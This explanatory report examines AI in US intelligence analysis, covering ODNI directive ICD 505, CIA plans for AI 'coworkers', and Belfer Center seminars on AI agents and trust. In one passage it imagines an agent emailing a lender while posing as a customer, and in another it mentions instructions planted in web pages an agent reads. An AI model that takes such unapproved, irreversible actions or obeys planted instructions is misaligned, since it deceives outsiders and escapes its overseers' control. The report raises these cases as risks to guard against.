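Two think tanks, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) in the United States and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, considered what to do when a full explanation is impossible. Their joint report, SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), drew on workshops held at the same time in Washington and Canberra. Like McMahon, they wanted AI to meet ICD 203. Failing that, they suggested agencies might treat AI as a source, much like a human informant. Analysts would judge it by its past performance, check random samples of its work and look for other sources that confirm its findings.

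This avoids the problem of unreliable explanations, but the comparison with an informant is weak. An informant can build up a record over years, while AI developers replace their models within months. Many intelligence judgments also can't be scored, because the right answer never becomes clear. And a model often reworks reports the analyst already has instead of bringing new information as an informant does, so counting it as another source could mean counting the same evidence twice.

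SCSP and its partner were also more impatient than McMahon. They found that managers had banned generative AI or limited it to narrow uses such as summarising documents. They urged managers to plan for what it would be able to do in three to five years, and to automate parts of the analytic process, possibly including some of the review. Intelligence practitioners at the workshops said that analysts develop expertise partly by reading material of marginal relevance, so an automated filter that removed all of it would make that expertise harder to develop. Analysts with less expertise would presumably also be worse at catching the tool's mistakes.

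### Rules and practice since 2024

ODNI has not added McMahon's paragraph to ICD 203. The directive now requires annual training in the standards but still does not mention AI.

ODNI has written rules on AI elsewhere. In December 2024 it issued a standard for citing open and commercial data, which also covers AI-powered services, according to Federal News Network. A month later it issued a directive on AI itself, *ICD 505, Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under it, staff remain "responsible and accountable" for analysis that draws on AI, and must be able to challenge and reject its output. Where relevant, agencies must design AI so that staff can meet ICD 203. They must also audit their AI, keep testing it and make sure their staff have basic AI skills. A council of the agencies' chief AI officers oversees the work, with a much wider remit than McMahon's working group would have had.

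The directive goes further than McMahon did on processing. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive, for instance with a watermark, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. An analyst would then have some warning that the material had already been through a model. The directive does not require independent judgment, which may be sensible because such judgment is hard to check. Most of its rules do not apply to free public AI tools that staff use on the same terms as everyone else.

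The overlap with McMahon's proposals does not show that ODNI took them from him. The directive builds on an October 2024 presidential memorandum, and McMahon himself refers to an AI ethics framework that the intelligence community already had in 2020. The US-Australian workshops took place before he published, so their concern with ICD 203 is not evidence of his influence either.

The directive's status became uncertain in June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance" without naming ICD 505. ODNI still listed the directive in July. The new memorandum called for a replacement policy on AI governance within 90 days, by early September, and an AI training curriculum within 120 days, by early October. Insurance Journal (2026) pointed out that the memorandum did not directly specify how much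 human involvement the use of AI requires.

The CIA has been moving towards the uses that worried McMahon. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments, edit their text and compare drafts against tradecraft standards. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he also said that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's headline, *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), makes a stronger claim than Defense One's article, which does not specify whether an analyst checked the report.

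The agency's leaders insist that people remain in charge. Ellis said the tools "won't do the thinking for our analysts". The CIA's director, Ratcliffe (2026), said "only people can decide which path to follow" in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*. He also said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach. Some former analysts see more danger in moving slowly. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier warns that without radical change the intelligence community could become obsolete before it realises.

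However, Ellis's distinction between drafting and thinking is doubtful. A key judgment is a report's main conclusion for the policymaker, and whoever drafts it chooses what to conclude and how firmly. Having a model compare a finished draft with the tradecraft standards is safer, because the analyst can decide whether each criticism is fair. Even that check is less useful if the same model wrote the draft, since it may overlook its own mistakes.

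## AI agents, trust and regulation in the project's seminars

McMahon's conditions assume that an analyst asks a question and a tool answers it. An AI agent needs less prompting because it chooses what to look up and uses the result to decide what to do next. The seminars on AI that the Intelligence Project held between 2024 and 2026 covered agents, as well as regulation, analysis and trust.

No serving fellow gave any of these talks. Karly Winkler and Guido Torres were former Belfer fellows, while Aaron Brown, David Priess and Vinh Nguyen were guests. Only people with a Harvard ID could attend, and the Chatham House Rule applied. The advance notices show only what the speakers planned to discuss. Wood's 2022 seminar was more open, and Gonzalez-Espinoza and colleagues could quote its speakers by name.

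### Regulation and cooperation between allies

Winkler, an Australian national security expert, and Torres, then chief operating officer of the Irregular Warfare Initiative, spoke in February 2024. The Belfer Center's notice, *Perspectives on Intelligence Challenges, Collaboration, and Emerging Technology*, lists AI, big data and collaboration among their subjects but does not specify which Belfer fellowship either had held. Torres's position on AI is hard to establish from the public record.

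Winkler had recently published *It Takes a Village to Regulate AI* with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The title suggests that no single body can regulate AI, but leaves open who else should take part and what powers they should have. There is a good case for sharing the job in intelligence work, because an agency that buys a commercial model depends on the developer to explain how it was trained, and the developer usually can't see how the model performs on secret files.

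The institute's later report with SCSP, which lists Wood but not Winkler as a contributor, has more detailed proposals. It suggests that the United States and Australia agree on ethical and analytic standards for AI, exchange test results, and try AI on a shared classified cloud. It warns that allies could find it harder to work together if they adopt different tools or move at different speeds. Exchanging test results would save effort only if the two uses were similar enough, as in Matthews's plan.

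### What an agent would do, and where a person would decide

SCSP and its partner imagined an analyst using several AI tools to look for illicit Chinese funding in Taiwanese media before an election. If she gave the search to an agent, it might go like this:

1. The analyst sets the question, the databases the agent may search, and anything it must not do, such as contact a company.
2. The agent divides the job into smaller tasks, such as listing each outlet's owners, lenders and main advertisers.
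3. It searches company records and news archives and translates what it finds.
4. It uses each result to choose the next search. If a broadcaster has a new lender, the agent looks for the lender's other clients and any links to the Chinese state.
5. It connects the records, drafts its findings and attaches a source to each.
6. The analyst checks the sources and considers innocent explanations, such as ordinary advertising.
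7. Officials decide whether to seek intercepts or a human source, and whether to warn Taiwan.

Lakshmi Raman, a CIA official responsible for AI, saw "tremendous potential" in agents that carry out such multi-step work across many databases, according to FedScoop. She also said that "it's really the humans who are taking on the risk", and that people set the intent and make the decisions. Her description fits the beginning and end of the Taiwanese search, but in between, the agent makes many small choices that nobody approves. It may drop an important lead, and the analyst will see sources only for what it found. A log of abandoned leads would help if the analyst had time to read it.

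The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has promised to take "smart risks" with AI and "course correct", as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*. Correcting course works for a mistaken draft, which an analyst can fix, but it works less well if the agent has emailed the lender while posing as a customer, because the agency can't take the message back. A person should therefore approve any action that outsiders might notice or that the agency couldn't undo. Even searches can reveal information, as the November 2026 breach of an open-source system suggests, and an agent may run far more of them than an analyst would.

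### Brown's case for agents

Brown's work at the CIA included mission planning for the raid against Osama bin Laden. According to the notice for his September 2025 Belfer Center seminar, *Applying Agentic AI*, he believes agents are about to produce an "epoch-level transformation" of work. The seminar was about using agents in strategic decisions about national security.

He told Wheatley (2026), in *Lumbra gets $25M in backing to help intelligence community deploy reliable AI*, that most organisations in fields such as healthcare, finance and law use agents for single tasks, if at all. He thinks this is because they lack the tools to make agents controllable, transparent and reliable.

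His company, Lumbra, sells such controls. Its platform runs agents on models from different developers and has three parts. Nebula traces each of an agent's claims to the original data, so experts can check it before anyone acts on it. StarChart links information from different datasets and labels it by sensitivity. Astrolabe tests agents before deployment, then monitors them and enforces rules on what they may do.

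In the Taiwanese search, Nebula should let the analyst trace a claim that the lender belongs to a Chinese state company to the record that supports it. This is close to what McMahon wanted from citations. But Nebula can't show her a record that the agent never opened. Checking also takes time, and agents may produce claims faster than experts can verify them. Analysts would then still be overloaded, but with findings to check instead of reports to read.

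Labels on separate records would not be enough for StarChart. The system is meant to link facts, and two harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined, so it would also have to assess how sensitive the combination is.

Brown has a large financial stake in agents. Lumbra raised $25 million in November 2026. Wheatley reports that Lumbra won a multimillion-dollar contract from an unnamed US intelligence agency two months after launching its platform, and that its agents were running on a top-secret network within six months. That is faster than the year or more Wood said a data contract could take. The Pentagon also chose Lumbra as one of two companies behind its Agent Network project. These deals are good evidence that agencies want agents, but they don't show how often Lumbra's agents are wrong or whether officials make better decisions with them.

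His commercial interest doesn't make his diagnosis wrong. The Bloomberg article *From CIA to CEO, Spies Step Out of the Shadows* (Tarabay, 2026) includes him among former CIA officers whose companies tackle problems they met in the field, particularly fragmented data. He may have started the company because he already held these views.

### Why human sources might still matter

Thomas Mulligan, a RAND Corporation researcher and former CIA case officer who was neither a fellow nor a speaker in these seminars, writes about AI and human spying. His article, *Espionage in Our AI Future*, leads the March 2026 extracts from CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2026). Mulligan (2026) says most work on AI and intelligence has been about analysis and has paid much less attention to case officers, who recruit and handle human sources. He accepts that the most advanced AI is already changing their work.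 He maintains that human intelligence still matters, although some people think new technology threatens it as a whole.

He also points out that the CIA was already interested in AI in 1964, when it was worried about Soviet research that included using machine learning to quickly assess how serious a burn was.

Brown and Mulligan can both be right, because the AI agents Brown sells work on information that someone has already recorded. They might find that a Chinese state company lent money to a broadcaster, but the records may not show whether the company asked for favourable coverage in return. An editor at the broadcaster might know. An AI agent could help a case officer decide whom to approach, but whether it could persuade someone to risk prison by talking is much less clear. The editor could also lie or misremember, so the officer would still want the financial records.

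The conflict is more likely to be over money and staff. If agency leaders come to believe that AI agents can find nearly everything they need, they may train fewer case officers and lose experience that they could not quickly replace.

Data tools also make it harder for spies to stay hidden. In a July 2025 column, reposted by Station HYPO as *How the spy game will work when there’s no place to hide* (2025), Washington Post columnist David Ignatius described companies working on both sides of this problem. One uses data to identify researchers who may have connections to Chinese intelligence. Another searches large datasets for patterns, as an advertising company might. A third moves mobile phone signals among accounts so that nobody can identify or intercept them. If a rival service has tools like the first two, a case officer may need one like the third to meet a source.

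Most of the founders Ignatius described were former CIA or military officers who feared that the intelligence community was adapting too slowly. Edward Bogan, a former CIA officer who works with a non-profit, said that technologically the agency "can feel like a sarcophagus". The complaint suits anyone selling technology to the agency, and it may be out of date, since Ratcliffe himself was calling for speed a year later.

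### What AI does well, and what would make it trustworthy

Priess spoke in October 2025 about which parts of analysis suit AI best and worst. He used to brief the attorney general and the FBI director from the President's Daily Brief and now works for a corporate risk firm, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *The Promise and Peril of AI and Intelligence Analysis* (2025). He appears to have published little on AI. His book *The President's Book of Secrets* (2016) is about how intelligence officials brief the president.

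SCSP reports that technologists at the US-Australian workshops expected AI to give policymakers more "self-service", so an official might put questions to a system instead of waiting for a briefer. Practitioners, who had worked as analysts or alongside them, expected less. They thought AI might track what policymakers needed and alert analysts when a new assessment differed from earlier ones. For analysis itself, the technologists expected more valuable assessments of more targets, while the practitioners wanted help with generating ideas, testing hypotheses and simple, low-risk work.

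Neither group was an ideal judge, since some of the technologists represented vendors and many practitioners knew less about where AI was heading. Models have improved since those workshops, which supports the technologists' view of what AI can do. But a briefer can notice that an official has misunderstood a warning or is asking the wrong question. A system that only answered the official's questions might miss this, however good its answers were.

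The Belfer Center's *How to Build Trust in AI* describes Nguyen's subject in April 2026 as "trust infrastructure", meaning security, assurance and governance at the foundation of AI systems. He had been the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer and was by then a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations.

For the Taiwanese search, security would include stopping an outsider from planting instructions in a web page the agent reads. Assurance would mean test results showing that the agent works and stays within its limits. Governance would settle who may authorise its actions and who answers for its mistakes. An agency can write its own rules and run its own tests, but it has less control over the foundation if it buys a model that a company has already trained. Nguyen, like Brown, has a business in the area. He founded a firm that advises executives and boards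 on building trust into AI.

### QLab and the press

QLab, the project's accelerator for student start-ups, has taught a more commercial idea of trust. At one session, founders heard that users care whether a tool helps them under pressure and fits the way they already work. According to the Belfer Center's *QLab Session Archives*, founders have to earn trust by showing users, rather than telling them, that a product addresses a real problem and improves their work from the start.

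That is sensible advice for getting a product adopted, but users can come to trust a tool before anyone knows how it fails. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment put in less effort when they had the better AI. An analyst whose agent saves hours every week could do the same, so an agency would need the tests and limits that Nguyen's theme implies even if its staff already liked the tool.

QLab holds weekly workshops and talks for its student teams in spring and summer. In one, its founder, Ryan Holte, and Andrew Ermitano of SpaceWERX, a US Space Force innovation unit, explained how the Department of Defense adopts technology from start-ups. Ignatius also wrote about QLab, and the Belfer Center quotes his observation that "Defense technology has become popular on campus". He found this surprising given the Trump administration's attacks on Harvard's supposedly "woke" culture. The quoted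 passage describes student interest and gives no example of an intelligence agency using the technology.

Two other seminars were about how new technology reaches government, without a clear focus on AI. Michael Kunkler, a guest and former In-Q-Tel executive, spoke in November 2025 about the organisations that support defence innovation, according to Belfer Center's *Advancing Security through Technological Innovation*. Christina Alfonso, who spoke in September 2026, is a Senior Associate of the project rather than a fellow or outside guest. The themes of her seminar in Belfer Center's *Leading in the Era of Global Competition and Innovation* are national security, investment and cooperation between government and business, and do not include AI.

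Journalists have written about Brown's company, other spy-technology start-ups and QLab, but apparently not about the seminars, which is unsurprising because the sessions are closed. The Belfer Center's *Intelligence* page lists a July 2025 Washington Post article, *A Band of Innovators Reimagines the Spy Game for a World With no Cover*, which appears to be Ignatius's start-up column under another title. It came out about two months before Brown's talk.
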